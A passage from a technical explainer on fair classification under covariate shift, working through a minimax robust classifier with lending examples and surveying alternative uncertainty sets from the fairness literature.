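−log p + log(1 − p) + μFp + r θ · Δφ + λ_a = 0

logit(p) = r θ · Δφ + λ_a + μFp

The score p is now on both sides, and no rearrangement isolates it. For the derivative in p, start from

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) + μFq = 0

Multiplying by p(1 − p) leaves p − q + μFq · p(1 − p) = 0, so

q = p / (1 − μFp(1 − p))

With μ = 0 this is q = p, as in RBA.

When the derivative in q is zero for everyone, changing the labels within the constraints no longer changes the objective, so log loss plus μ times the signed gap is the same for every labelling in the uncertainty set. The game controls only this total, so a change in one term can offset a change in the other. For example, if μ is positive and the real labels produce a signed gap 0.1 above the one under Q, the real log loss must be 0.1μ lower than under Q.

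### How the penalty moves the scores

When μ is positive, the aim is to reduce group 1's advantage, but the term μFp in the formula for logit(p) is positive in group 1 and so appears to raise its scores. The marginal constraint explains this apparent contradiction.

Take a target with two groups of equal size, in which everyone in a group has the same file. Suppose that 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 are positive, so that g̃_1 = 0.3 and g̃_0 = 0.2. Γ then fixes q at 0.6 for everyone in group 1 and at 0.4 for everyone in group 0. Solving q = p / (1 − μFp(1 − p)) for p at several penalty weights gives these scores:

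| Penalty weight μ | Score p, group 1 | Score p, group 0 | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.66 |

When μ is positive, the denominator in the formula for q is below 1 in group 1 and above 1 in group 0, so q is larger than p for every member of group 1 and smaller than p for every member of group 0. Q assigns more positive labels in group 1 because each one there adds to P's penalty. But Γ fixes the average q in each group at RBA's average. Since q is above p throughout group 1, the average p must be below RBA's average in that group and, by the same argument, above it in group 0.

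The multiplier λ_a shifts the scores. At μ = 0.2, the term μFp adds 0.33 to the log-odds in group 1, but the rest of the formula falls from 0.41 (the log-odds of 0.6) to −0.33, so the score is 0.5. In group 0, μFp subtracts 0.5 and the rest rises from −0.41 to 0.5, so the score is also 0.5.

### The ceiling on scores

Since q is a probability, it cannot exceed 1. In the formula for q, that requires

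p ≤ 1 − μFp(1 − p)

μFp(1 − p) ≤ 1 − p

p ≤ 1/(μF)

The cap of 1/(μF) limits p only when μF is greater than 1. In group 1, this cap equals g̃_1/μ. With g̃_1 = 0.3 and μ = 1.5, nobody in group 1 can score above 0.2, whatever their features.

This ceiling comes from P's side of the game. Suppose Q labels someone in group 1 positive with certainty. P's total loss for that person is then −log p + 5p, which is 4.61 at p = 0.9, 3.19 at 0.5 and 2.61 at 0.2. Below 0.2, the log loss grows faster than the penalty shrinks, so P's best prediction is 0.2 even if the person is certain to repay. For people at the ceiling, q is 1 and the equation for logit(p) no longer holds, because Q would raise q further if probabilities could exceed 1.

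The ceiling takes effect at a smaller penalty weight for groups with few positives. If g̃_1 is 0.05, a penalty weight of 0.1 limits everyone in group 1 to 0.5. When μ is negative, the ceiling applies to group 0 instead and equals g̃_0/|μ|. The classifier for unshifted data also has a floor for the group that the penalty favours. The classifier in Theorem 1 has no floor, because the penalty is proportional to q and vanishes for anyone labelled negative under Q.

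### Applicants unlike anyone in the source

As r approaches zero, the features drop out of the formula:

logit(p) = λ_a + μFp

Everyone in the same group then gets the same score. RBA would give them all 0.5, but here λ_a and μF differ between the groups, so two people from different groups with identical files can get different scores even though the source has no information about either.

An example shows how far apart the scores can be. Half of each group in the target is familiar, meaning that the source data determine their repayment rates, and the other half is unlike anyone in the source. Familiar members repay 80% of the time in group 1 and 40% of the time in group 0. RBA gives 0.5 to everyone else, and its averages become the marginals in Γ. The signed gap under Q is zero when μ is about 0.237.

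| | q | Score at μ = 0 | Score at μ = 0.237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, familiar | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Group 1, unfamiliar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Group 0, familiar | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Group 0, unfamiliar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The true positive rates start at 0.68 and 0.46, and both end at 0.57. Part of this correction comes from changing the scores of the unfamiliar applicants to 0.41 in group 1 and 0.62 in group 0, although nothing suggests that the two halves differ. The game equalises average scores, and applying a cut-off can make the rates unequal again. A lender that approves scores above 0.5 would turn away all the unfamiliar members of group 1 and approve everyone in group 0. By Q's labels, its true positive rates would be 62% for group 1 and 100% for group 0.

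### Training the classifier

What remains is to find θ and λ. Before training starts, the lender needs an estimate of r for every person in both data sets, the marginals g̃_1 and g̃_0 from RBA, and a value of μ. Algorithm 1 starts with random θ and with λ at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. For each person, solve the equation for logit(p) by binary search, and compute q from p.
2. Average φ over the source records, once with the recorded labels and once with Q's, and move θ to shrink the difference.
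3. Compute the share of the whole target that is in group k and positive under Q, and move λ_k to bring it closer to g̃_k.

With a step size η that shrinks over time, the updates are

θ ← θ + η · (E_src[φ] − E_src,Q[φ] − C∇‖θ‖)

λ_k ← λ_k + η · (g̃_k − E_trg,Q[g_k])

(As printed, the algorithm omits the old values of θ and λ and adds the C term instead of subtracting it. The signs here follow the derivation.) For example, if Q labels too few salaried people positive in the source, the entry of θ for salaried work rises, and so do p and q for salaried people everywhere.

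The binary search in step 1 tries the midpoint of an interval, checks whether logit(p) − μFp is above or below its required value, and keeps the half that contains the solution. About 20 halvings locate p to within a millionth. Rezaei and colleagues justify the search on the grounds that this function is monotonic, but over the whole range from 0 to 1 that is true only when μF is at most 4. Above that, the function rises, falls and rises again. With μF = 5 and the other terms at zero, a search over the whole range would return a score of 0.993, for which q would be 1.03. The correct answer is the ceiling, 0.2. The function always rises between zero and the ceiling, so a search confined to that interval is safe.

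Step 2 can use a random subset of the source records at a time, but step 3 needs the full target batch because Γ involves an average over all applicants. Neither step calculates the loss on the target, which would require labels. For a fixed μ, the problem that remains after solving for p and q is convex in θ and λ, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

The term with C is L2 regularisation, the penalty on large parameters that loosens Ξ. Training stops when the mismatch and the regulariser push θ equally hard in opposite directions, so some mismatch remains, and a larger C allows more of it. Some slack is reasonable because a few hundred records give only approximate averages. Liu and Ziebart note that, for RBA, the amount of slack can be chosen from standard bounds on sampling error in the source. However, Algorithm 1 regularises θ but not λ, so Q has to match the guessed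 marginals exactly even though it may miss the averages that come from real repayments.

### Is the classifier too cautious?

Preparing for the worst case can leave a classifier with little to say. An anonymous reviewer of Liu and Ziebart's paper objected in 2014 that RBA mostly did only marginally better than giving every label the same probability. The researchers replied with new experiments in which the source was biased and the target was a fair sample of the full data. These are the log losses, on a scale where a coin flip scores 1 and lower is better:

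| Data set | Logistic regression | Importance weighting | RBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 3.90 | 2.98 | 0.95 |
| Car (acceptable or not) | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Tic-tac-toe (win for X or not) | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Nursery (recommended or not) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

RBA barely beats a coin flip on two data sets, but the other methods do worse than a coin flip on three because they give high probability to wrong labels. Liu and Ziebart argued that a real system needs to answer "I don't know" in such cases. On the nursery data, however, the other methods generalised well, and RBA's cautious predictions made its loss one and a half times theirs.

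The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. Suppose a person has ten independent features, each 0.8 times as common in the source as in the target. The joint ratio is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. If θ would give this person a probability of 0.9 without a shift, RBA gives 0.56.

*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, by the same two researchers, accepted the objection in 2017 and offered two remedies. One gives selected features their own density ratios. With a separate ratio of 0.8 for each of the ten features, the score in the example is 0.85. In the paper's tests on documents in several languages, with six categories to predict, RBA's log loss was between 2.4 and 2.5, close to random guessing. Separate ratios reduced it to between 1.7 and 2.0, while logistic regression scored between 6.5 and 12.7. On a spam data set the loss fell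 from 1.80 to 0.85. (A coin flip scores at most 1 on two categories, so plain RBA was doing worse than chance there, and excessive caution alone cannot explain that.)

Separate ratios require a stronger assumption. For each selected feature, the lender must assume that the source averages still hold after reweighting the records to match the target's mix of the other features. This is a milder form of importance weighting and has some of its instability. If the lender makes this assumption for all features at once, the method becomes importance weighting, as Liu and Ziebart proved in 2014. At the opposite extreme, RBA assumes only that the source averages carry over to the target.

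The other remedy replaces the log loss with the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes. The resulting classifier makes more confident predictions where the two populations overlap and stays uncertain elsewhere. Its average accuracy was the highest of the methods compared on four small data sets, but the comparison did not include RBA, and one of the four differences was not significant.

The 2021 fair classifier has neither remedy. It uses the log loss and one joint ratio, so it inherits RBA's caution. Cautious predictions can look fair, because a classifier that gives everyone the same score has a gap of exactly zero. Rezaei and colleagues made this point about coin flips in their earlier paper, and proposed judging a fair classifier by the extra error it incurs for each reduction in unfairness.

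## How the penalty weight is set and what it guarantees

The training procedure takes the penalty weight μ as given. Rezaei and colleagues use the weight at which the signed gap under Q is zero, rather than leaving μ to the lender's preference. The lender can calculate that gap without waiting for any repayments in the target region, because the labels come from Q.

### The search for a zero gap

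For each candidate weight, the lender trains the classifier and then computes the signed gap from the resulting p and q. In their experiments, Rezaei and colleagues tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Where the gap changed sign between neighbouring weights, they used binary search to find the weight at which it was zero. The first pass takes 21 training runs, and halving an interval ten times then locates μ to within 0.0001.

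The search covers both positive and negative weights because the weight μ that closes the gap is normally positive if RBA favours group 1 and negative if it favours group 0. Swapping the names of the groups only reverses the sign of μ.

Equalized odds adds a second weight and requires both gaps to reach zero together. Halving a single interval cannot do that, and the paper describes the search only for a single weight.

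### A worked example

This example again uses the target with two groups of equal size, in which everyone in a group has the same file. The label rates are 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0, so g̃_1 = 0.3 and g̃_0 = 0.2. Log loss is in nats (natural logarithms), and the last column is the value of the game, which is log loss plus μ times the gap.

| Penalty weight μ | Score p, group 1 | Score p, group 0 | Signed gap | Log loss | Value |
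|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.1 | 0.551 | 0.449 | 0.101 | 0.678 | 0.688 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 0.451 | 0.549 | −0.097 | 0.717 | 0.688 |

The row for μ = 0.1 is easy to check by hand. The solution of the game requires q = p / (1 − μFp(1 − p)). In group 1, q is 0.6 and μF is 0.1/0.3, or one third, so

0.6 · (1 − p(1 − p)/3) = p

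p² − 6p + 3 = 0

p = 3 − √6 = 0.551

In group 0, q is 0.4 and μF is −0.1/0.2 = −0.5. The same steps give p² + 4p − 2 = 0, so p = √6 − 2 = 0.449. Everyone in a group has the same score, so that score is also the group's true positive rate, and the gap between the two groups is 0.101. The log loss in group 1 is −0.6 · log 0.551 − 0.4 · log 0.449 = 0.678, and group 0 has the same loss by symmetry.

The rule sets μ = 0.2, where everyone scores 0.5 and the log loss is the same as for a coin flip. This large increase in loss is unavoidable for this target because members of the same group have identical records. Equal true positive rates therefore require a single score for everyone, and 0.5 has the lowest loss.

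More generally, no predictor with a zero gap against the final Q has a lower log loss against that Q than P does. If one did, its total of log loss and weighted gap would also be lower than P's, but P minimizes that total.

### Trade-off curves and the L2 weight

Many fairness methods have a weight that users are meant to vary. Memarrast raises the fairness penalty of a ranking method from 0 to 20 in one experiment and from 0 to 10 in another, and plots ranking quality against the disparity between groups. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* treats its fairness weight as a setting to tune and plots prediction error against the violation of equalized odds. More recently, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) varied the fairness weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1 for one of the methods it compared.

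The worked example shows why a sweep over μ is useful. Going from μ = 0 to μ = 0.1 removes half the gap and adds 0.005 to the log loss. Removing the other half adds another 0.015. A lender that could tolerate a gap of ten points might reasonably stop at μ = 0.1. When Q's labels are fixed, as they are here, μ is the rate at which log loss rises as the gap shrinks at each point of the curve, so at μ = 0.2, reducing the gap by a further 0.01 adds about 0.002 to the log loss. The zero-gap rule selects the point where the gap is zero, whether or not the last reductions in the gap justify the added log loss.

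The rule does have the practical advantage of not requiring a trade-off curve. Researchers can measure each point on that curve accurately with test labels, but the lender has no target labels and would have to rely on Q's estimates.

Memarrast also questions whether the trade-offs people specify are the right ones. The thesis proposes learning from past human decisions instead, and aims for a classifier that beats those decisions on accuracy and several fairness measures at once.

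The L2 regulariser, which loosens the source constraint, has its own weight, C, which does not enter the gap term. Rezaei and colleagues had no target labels for tuning C, so they chose it from seven values ranging from 0.00001 to 10 as if there were no shift. For the earlier classifier, which assumes no shift, they could select C by the classifier's log loss on held-out data from the same population.

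A larger C lets Q move its labels further, which changes the gap at any given μ, so the lender has to fix C before searching for μ. A value of C that gives good predictions on source data may still leave Q too free for the search to work as intended.

### Why the adversary needs tight constraints

Binary search is safe if the gap steadily falls, or steadily rises, as μ increases. Rezaei and colleagues assume the gap does this near its zero, provided the source averages and target group marginals leave Q "sufficiently constrained". They call the assumption mild and don't derive it, but Definition 1 shows where it comes from and when it fails.

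Start with the value of the game, V(μ). Where the game has a unique solution, the slope of V is the signed gap:

V′(μ) = gap under Q at the solution

With P and Q held fixed, a small increase in μ changes the objective by the gap times the increase. P and Q also adjust, but each is already a best reply to the other, so their adjustments affect the value only to second order. In the worked example, V rises by 0.015 between μ = 0 and μ = 0.1, an average slope of 0.15, which is midway between the gaps at the two ends. Finding a μ with zero gap therefore means finding a point where V is flat.

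Suppose the constraints fix Q's labels completely. For any one predictor, log loss plus μ times the gap is then a straight line in μ. P chooses the predictor with the lowest value at each μ, so V is the lower edge of a family of straight lines and is therefore concave. The slope of V is the gap, which falls as μ increases and crosses zero once, where V peaks. In the table, this happens at μ = 0.2.

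In this case μ is an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, like ν in the earlier classifier for unshifted data. For any given θ, Rezaei and colleagues find ν exactly by sorting the scores of the known positives in each group and moving the two truncation points, so they need no outer search over weights.

If P is fixed and only Q chooses, Q takes the highest line at each μ. The upper edge of a family of lines is convex, so the gap never falls as μ increases. When both players choose, they push the gap in opposite directions, and the result depends on which has more freedom to change it.

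The adversary can win this contest in an ordinary case. Suppose there are two identical groups of 100 people, each with 20 strong files and 80 weak ones. In the source, which has the same mix of people, 80% of people with strong files and 5% of people with weak files are positive. Each group therefore has 16 + 4 = 20 positives, and g̃_1 = g̃_0 = 0.1. The feature function records whether a file is strong or weak but not the group, so Ξ fixes the label rates only for the two groups pooled. Γ fixes 20 positives in each group.

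Q can still vary in only one way, by moving positive labels from weak to strong files in group 1 and from strong to weak files in group 0. At the extreme, all 20 positives in group 1 have strong files, while group 0 has 12 positives with strong files and 8 with weak ones. The last column below shows the results of solving the game at several penalty weights. The middle column shows the same target with label rates fixed in each group separately.

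| Penalty weight μ | Signed gap, label rates fixed in each group | Signed gap, label rates fixed for the pooled groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.15 | −0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.18 | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.41 | −0.05 |

In the pooled case, a positive μ at first increases group 1's advantage under Q. P lowers group 1's scores to reduce its penalty, but Q moves the group's positive labels to the people who still score highly, which has a stronger effect. P's effect matches Q's only when nearly all of group 1's positives have strong files.

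The gap is therefore zero at weights of 0, about 0.18 and, because the groups are identical, about −0.18. At μ = 0, strong files score 0.80 and weak files 0.05 in both groups, as they should. At μ = 0.18, strong files score 0.54 and weak files 0.004 in group 1, compared with 0.80 and 0.11 in group 0. If the real labels follow the source rates, the true positive rates at μ = 0.18 are 0.44 in group 1 and 0.66 in group 0. Choosing that weight because its gap is zero would therefore create a real gap of 22 points between two identical groups.

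If group 1 started with a small advantage of one or two points, the crossing nearest to zero would lie at a slightly negative μ, even though a negative weight rewards P for favouring group 1. Binary search would still find that crossing, since it only needs a continuous function with opposite signs at the two ends. The monotonicity assumption matters because it rules out both multiple crossings and crossings where the weight rewards P for favouring the group that is already ahead.

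### How tight is tight enough?

For weights near zero, the two equations of the solution give an exact answer. With Q's labels fixed, a small μ lowers each person's score by μu, where

u = F · q² · (1 − q)

Let ‖u‖² be the average of u²/(q(1 − q)) over the target. Let v be the part of u that Q could copy as a change in its own labels without breaking Ξ or Γ. (Technically, v is the orthogonal projection of u onto the permitted changes, using the same measure of size.) To first order, Q moves its labels by 2μv and P moves its scores by 2μv − μu. The slope of the gap at μ = 0 is then

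4‖v‖² − ‖u‖²

So the gap falls only if ‖v‖² is less than a quarter of ‖u‖². When the constraints fix all the labels, v is zero and the gap always falls. In the first worked example, ‖u‖² is 0.96, which gives a predicted gap of 0.104 at μ = 0.1, close to the exact 0.101. In the example with strong and weak files, ‖u‖² is 2.06 and ‖v‖² is 0.98, nearly half of ‖u‖², so the gap initially rises at a rate of 1.85.

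A lender could calculate both quantities from RBA's predictions before starting the search. The calculation covers only weights near zero, but those weights matter when RBA's gap is already small.

In their experiments, Rezaei and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that the features are expressive enough to constrain Q, but their feature list has no products of feature and group. Adding such products would replace the results in the table's last column with those in the middle one. It would also require enough labelled records from each group to estimate the extra averages, and a lender worried about a rare group may not have them.

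### What a zero gap guarantees

Call the solution at the chosen weight P∗ and Q∗, and write L for the log loss and G for the signed gap. Q∗ is the adversary's best reply to P∗, so no other Q in the uncertainty set gives a higher total:

L(P∗, Q) + μG(P∗, Q) ≤ L(P∗, Q∗) + μG(P∗, Q∗)

At the chosen weight G(P∗, Q∗) is zero, which leaves

μG(P∗, Q) ≤ L(P∗, Q∗) − L(P∗, Q)

for every permitted Q. The paper does not state this inequality, but it follows directly from Definition 1. If the real labels belong to the uncertainty set, it holds for them too.

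When μ is positive, group 1 can have an advantage only if the log loss against the real labels is lower than against Q∗, and the advantage is at most the difference in loss divided by μ. Suppose a classifier has a log loss of 0.693 against Q∗ and 0.650 against the real labels. With μ = 0.2, the real gap is at most 0.043/0.2 = 0.215. With μ = 0.02, the limit is 2.15, which is useless because two true positive rates cannot differ by more than 1. With μ = 0, the inequality no longer includes the gap.

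The guarantee is therefore weakest where RBA already looks fair and the search for μ stops near zero. Memarrast reports that this happened on the COMPAS records under the larger shifts. A small μ may mean that the classifier treats the groups alike, but because Q∗ also has to keep the log loss high, it may instead mean that Q∗ is not the labelling that would expose a difference.

In the example with strong and weak files, both groups get the same scores at μ = 0, and the gap against Q∗ is exactly zero. But Q may also put all of group 1's positives among the strong files and only 12 of group 0's. The true positive rates are then 0.80 and 0.50, a gap of 0.30. Reversing the groups gives −0.30, so even when the gap against Q∗ is zero, the permitted gaps run from −0.30 to 0.30.

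The limit also works in only one direction. If μ is positive and group 0 has the advantage, the left side of the inequality is negative, and the real gap can be large as long as the log loss rises to match. In an extreme case, the other classifier in the example, with μ = 0.18, has a signed gap that runs from −0.47 to 0.02 over all the labels that Q may choose, so group 1 can be at most two points ahead but up to 47 points behind. A negative weight limits group 0's advantage instead. The inequality doesn't limit DEO in either case, because DEO ignores the sign of the gap.

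The lender could do better by calculating the range of permitted gaps directly. Once P∗ is fixed, the gap and the constraints are all linear in Q's labels. Ξ refers to source records, but weighting each target person by the density ratio r turns it into an average over the target. The largest and smallest permitted gaps can therefore be found with two linear programs, which are routine to solve even with thousands of unknowns. The published procedure stops at a zero gap against Q∗ and does not include this step.

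The range may well be wide. With the 12 equations that constrain the labels in a COMPAS sample, such a program has an optimal solution in which at most 12 people get a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and everyone else gets a definite label. Q∗ gives far less definite labels, because the log loss rewards uncertainty. A lender that tests fairness only against Q∗ therefore covers just one set of fairly uncertain labels out of a very varied collection.

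All of these limits assume that the real labels belong to the uncertainty set. Strictly speaking, they almost never do, because the lender has only estimated the marginals. Each error loosens the inequality by the error times the multiplier for that constraint, θ or λ, so small errors have a limited effect. The lender knows the multipliers from training, but not the errors. An error in the marginals also distorts G.

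Concept shift can push the labels much further outside the source constraint. Suppose that in the example many people in group 0 with strong files lose their jobs, so that only 6 of the group's 20 positives have strong files and 14 have weak ones. The source constraint permits only Q with at least 12 strong files among those positives. The classifier with identical scores for both groups has a true positive rate of 0.275 in group 0. If the source rates still hold in group 1, the rate there is 0.65, so the real gap is 0.375, outside the range of −0.30 to 0.30 that the lender would have calculated.

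## Other ways to limit the unknown target distribution

The adversary in Definition 1 changes only labels, and the source constraint limits it to covariate shift. Other researchers have instead modeled uncertainty in the mix of people, the details in their files, or how many members of each group repay.

The invented lender, which approves salaried applicants and rejects self-employed ones, can serve as a test case. Its true positive rate in the source is 80% for both groups. The only change from source to target is that the salaried share of group 0 falls from 50% to 20%.

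### Any reweighting of the training records

Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, let the adversary give each labelled record any weight, as long as no weight is negative and they sum to 1. If h is 1 for people the rule approves and 0 for everyone else, the demographic parity gap under weights w is

gap_w(h) = | Σ_{a=1} wᵢhᵢ / Σ_{a=1} wᵢ − Σ_{a=0} wᵢhᵢ / Σ_{a=0} wᵢ |

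For equalized odds, each sum covers only people with the same recorded label. Training minimises the worst-case loss over rules that satisfy gap_w(h) ≤ ε for every w. The weights that maximise the loss can therefore differ from the weights used to test fairness, whereas Definition 1 uses a single Q for both.

This protects against many changes. For example, if salaried people start to default, the adversary can represent the change by giving more weight to the salaried defaulters already on record. The lender needs no data from the target. Mandal and colleagues also show that harmful reweightings can be hard to spot. On the COMPAS records, a standard fair classifier had a demographic parity gap of at most 0.02, but the gap rose to at least 0.2 after a reweighting that barely changed the distribution of any single feature.

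Taken literally, though, the set is too large to be useful for demographic parity. The adversary can put all of group 1's weight on one salaried person and all of group 0's weight on one self-employed person, which gives a gap of 1. It can do the same to any rule that approves somebody in the sample and rejects somebody else. Randomised rules help only a little. With a limit of 0.05 on the gap, the lender could use its salaried rule one time in twenty and would have to treat everyone alike the rest of the time. Equalized odds also allows a rule that gets every training record right, because its gap is zero under all weights. The definition therefore already implies the trade-off between accuracy and robust fairness that Mandal and colleagues report from their experiments.

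The weights appear in both the numerators and the denominators, so finding the worst ones is a nonlinear problem. Fixing each group's total weight makes it a linear program, for the same reason that Γ makes the signed gap linear. Rezaei and colleagues use one pair of marginals estimated by RBA, while Mandal and colleagues try a grid of possible totals and keep the worst result. Their outer loop then alternates between raising the weights of badly predicted records and fitting a new fair classifier. After T rounds, the average of these classifiers has a worst-case loss within √(2/T) + α of the best possible. Here α is the error in each fitting step, and reducing the first term to 0.01 takes 20,000 rounds.

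### Uncertain selection probabilities

A narrower set allows only reweightings close to an estimate. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, treat the source as a biased sample of the target. Each person enters the sample with a probability P(s = 1 | x, a) that depends on features and group but not on the label, so the covariate shift assumption still holds. Dividing by this probability undoes the bias, which amounts to importance weighting. The adversary may choose any selection probability that satisfies

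|P(s = 1 | x, a) − P̂(s = 1 | x, a)| ≤ ε

where P̂ is the estimate. With ε = 0.05, a person with an estimated probability of 0.5 gets a weight between 1.8 and 2.2, up to a constant. For someone with an estimate of 0.1, the weight can be anywhere from 6.7 to 20. The adversary therefore has the most freedom over the people whom the sample nearly missed, and these are the people for whom importance weighting is least reliable.

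Du and Wu offer two algorithms. The first, for lenders with unlabelled target data, estimates the selection probabilities by comparing the two populations. The second, for lenders without such data, groups the training records into clusters, assumes that everyone in a cluster had the same chance of selection, and lets that chance vary within a range around a uniform rate.

Their fairness criterion is demographic parity, but the algorithms instead limit the weighted covariance between group membership and signed distance from the decision boundary, which is easier to optimise. This covariance can be zero even when approval rates differ widely between the groups. Suppose everyone in group 1 is one unit above the boundary, while half of group 0 is three units above it and the other half one unit below. The average signed distance is 1 in both groups, so with equal weights the covariance is zero,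 but the lender approves all of group 1 and only half of group 0.

Du and Wu conclude that their classifier is fair for every selection probability within the range. That doesn't follow from their method, which enforces the fairness limit only at the probabilities the adversary has currently chosen to raise the loss. Other probabilities in the range may produce a larger fairness gap.

The method is easiest to justify when the lender knows roughly how its sample was selected. A lender that once accepted only applicants from certain branches, for instance, may have good estimates of the selection probabilities and need to allow only for modest errors in them. Guarding against such errors reduces accuracy far less than guarding against every reweighting.

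### Bounds for a classifier that already exists

A lender may only want to know how unfair its present rule could become, rather than retrain it. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, answer that question for any given classifier. They measure how far each group's distribution moves from source to target, assume a separate limit B_g on this shift for each group, and define the worst case as the largest disparity over all targets within those limits.

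Their result for demographic parity under covariate shift is

gap_trg ≤ gap_src + Σ_g √(β_g(1 − β_g) · Var_src[ω_g])

Here β_g is the approval rate of group g in the source, and ω_g(x) = P_trg(x | g)/P_src(x | g) is the importance weight within the group. The formula holds because the change in a group's approval rate equals the covariance between the decision and the importance weight, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

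For the lender, the source gap is 60% − 50% = 0.1. Group 1 doesn't move, so its term is zero. In group 0 the weights are 0.4 for salaried people and 1.6 for self-employed people, with a variance of 0.36, and β is 0.5. The bound is

0.1 + √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.4

The actual gap in the target is also 0.4 (60% − 20%). The bound is exact here because the lender's decision depends on precisely the feature that shifts. If group 0 had become 80% salaried, the actual gap would be only 0.2, but the variance and the bound would be the same because the formula contains the size of each group's shift and not its direction.

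Chen and colleagues also apply the theorem to applicants who respond to the rule. The applicants' features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender approves everyone above a threshold τ. People up to m below the threshold try to get over it, and those who start closer are more likely to succeed. The importance weights then have variance 2m/3, so the theorem adds √(τ(1 − τ) · 2m/3) for each group. The published proposition omits the square root, which makes the bound fail. With τ = 0.5 and m = 0.1, half of those who try succeed, so the group's approval rate rises by 0.05. If only one group responds, the published formula allows the gap to grow by only 0.017, while the corrected one allows 0.129.

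The theorem is less informative for equalized opportunity. If the lender knows that each group's true positive rate must lie between l_g and u_g, the gap is at most the largest difference between an endpoint of one group's range and an endpoint of the other's. Finding the ranges is the hard part. One can derive them from the geometry of the problem, as Chen and colleagues do in an appendix, or with linear programs like those suggested above for checking P∗. Either way, the result limits the gap in both directions, unlike the saddle-point inequality.

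All these bounds depend on B_g. If the lender has unlabelled target data, it can set B_g by estimating the variance of the weights. Otherwise it has to assume a value, but it can still calculate the largest shift at which its rule would be acceptable.

### Small changes to people's files

Reweighting changes how many people of each kind a population contains, but not their individual records. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) instead lets the records change. Its audit uses the Wasserstein distance between two populations, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other. Each person's movement is the distance between their old record and their new one. A classifier passes if its unfairness is at most ε in every population within distance δ of the data. The definition covers demographic parity, equalized opportunity and equalized odds.

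Moving a person to another group or giving them another label has infinite cost. Every population in the ball around the audited data therefore has the same share of people in each combination of group and label as that data. This constraint resembles Γ, except that it fixes the shares at their values in the audited data, which here come from the source. Group 0 has 50 repayers in the lender's source region and 32 in the target, so the target lies outside the ball, however large δ is.

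The set contains changes that covariate shift excludes. A person's label stays the same when their features change, so a repayer whose recorded income falls still counts as a repayer, and the repayment rate at the lower income rises.

In the simplest version, each person can move by at most δ, so only decisions about people within δ of the decision boundary can change. The largest signed gap for equalized opportunity is the current gap, plus the share of group 1's positives whom the rule rejects by less than δ, plus the share of group 0's positives whom it approves by less than δ. Suppose each group has 50 repayers and the lender approves 40 of them. If five rejected repayers in group 1 and four approved ones in group 0 are within δ of the boundary, the approval rates can become 45/50 and 36/50, a gap of 0.18. If group 0 had only ten repayers, eight of them approved, moving the same four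 people would reduce its rate to 4/10 and widen the gap to 0.50.

Small groups are therefore much harder to certify. According to a simplified condition in the paper, a classifier passes if

P(distance to boundary < δ) / (smaller of the two shares) + current gap ≤ ε

The shares are the fractions of the whole population in each of the two sets of people whose rates the criterion compares. If 2% of the population is near the boundary and the positives in group 0 make up 5% of the population, the first term alone is 0.4.

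Other versions give the adversary a total budget for movement instead of a limit per person. Finding the worst case is then a packing problem. Moving a person across the boundary increases the gap by some amount and uses budget equal to their distance from the boundary raised to the power q. The adversary moves people in order of gap increase per unit of budget, largest first, until the budget runs out. With 1,000 records, δ = 0.01 and q = 2, the budget is 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1. Moving someone who is 0.1 away from the boundary uses 0.01, so the adversary can move ten such people. Sorting people is quick, and computing the distances takes most of the time.

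Ehyaei and colleagues add a guarantee for finite samples. With enough records, the worst-case unfairness around the sample is, with high probability, at least as large as the real unfairness in the population that produced it, for all classifiers in the family at once. This inequality covers only sampling error. To also cover a further shift of size δ, they advise enlarging the radius by an amount proportional to 1/√N. They also drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records each from a set of home equity credit applications and trained a classifier on each sample. The worst-case estimate usually exceeded the classifier's gap on the full data set, as intended.

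This kind of audit suits a lender that knows nothing about the next population but expects its records to change slightly, perhaps because applicants round their incomes up or a question is worded differently on a new form. It is much less suitable for a lender moving to a region where one group has many more self-employed people.

### A ball around a summary statistic

The uncertainty sets so far contain populations. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, simplify the problem by putting the uncertainty on a small table that summarises how decisions depend on groups. For each decision i and group j, the table contains

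M_ij = P(Ŷ = i, A = j) / √(P(Ŷ = i) · P(A = j))

The fairness penalty is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix M. With two decisions and two groups, the singular values of M are 1 and ρ, where ρ is the absolute value of the correlation between decision and group. The penalty is then 1 + ρ², which is smallest when demographic parity holds. The adversary may change the singular values by up to ε in a chosen norm.

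If the norm adds up the absolute changes and the first singular value stays at 1, as it must in any real population, the worst case is

1 + ρ² + 2ερ + ε² = 1 + (ρ + ε)²

The adversary adds ε to the correlation. For the lender's rule, ρ is 0.10 in the source and 0.41 in the target, so the target is covered if ε is at least 0.31. The source data give no basis for choosing that value. The term ε² is the same for every classifier, so robustness affects training only through the extra penalty 2ερ, which pushes the classifier further toward demographic parity in the source.

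Baharlouei and Razaviyayn use another norm, the Euclidean one, for the tests on census data. Writing T for the sum of squared entries, the worst case is then

T + 2ε√T + ε²

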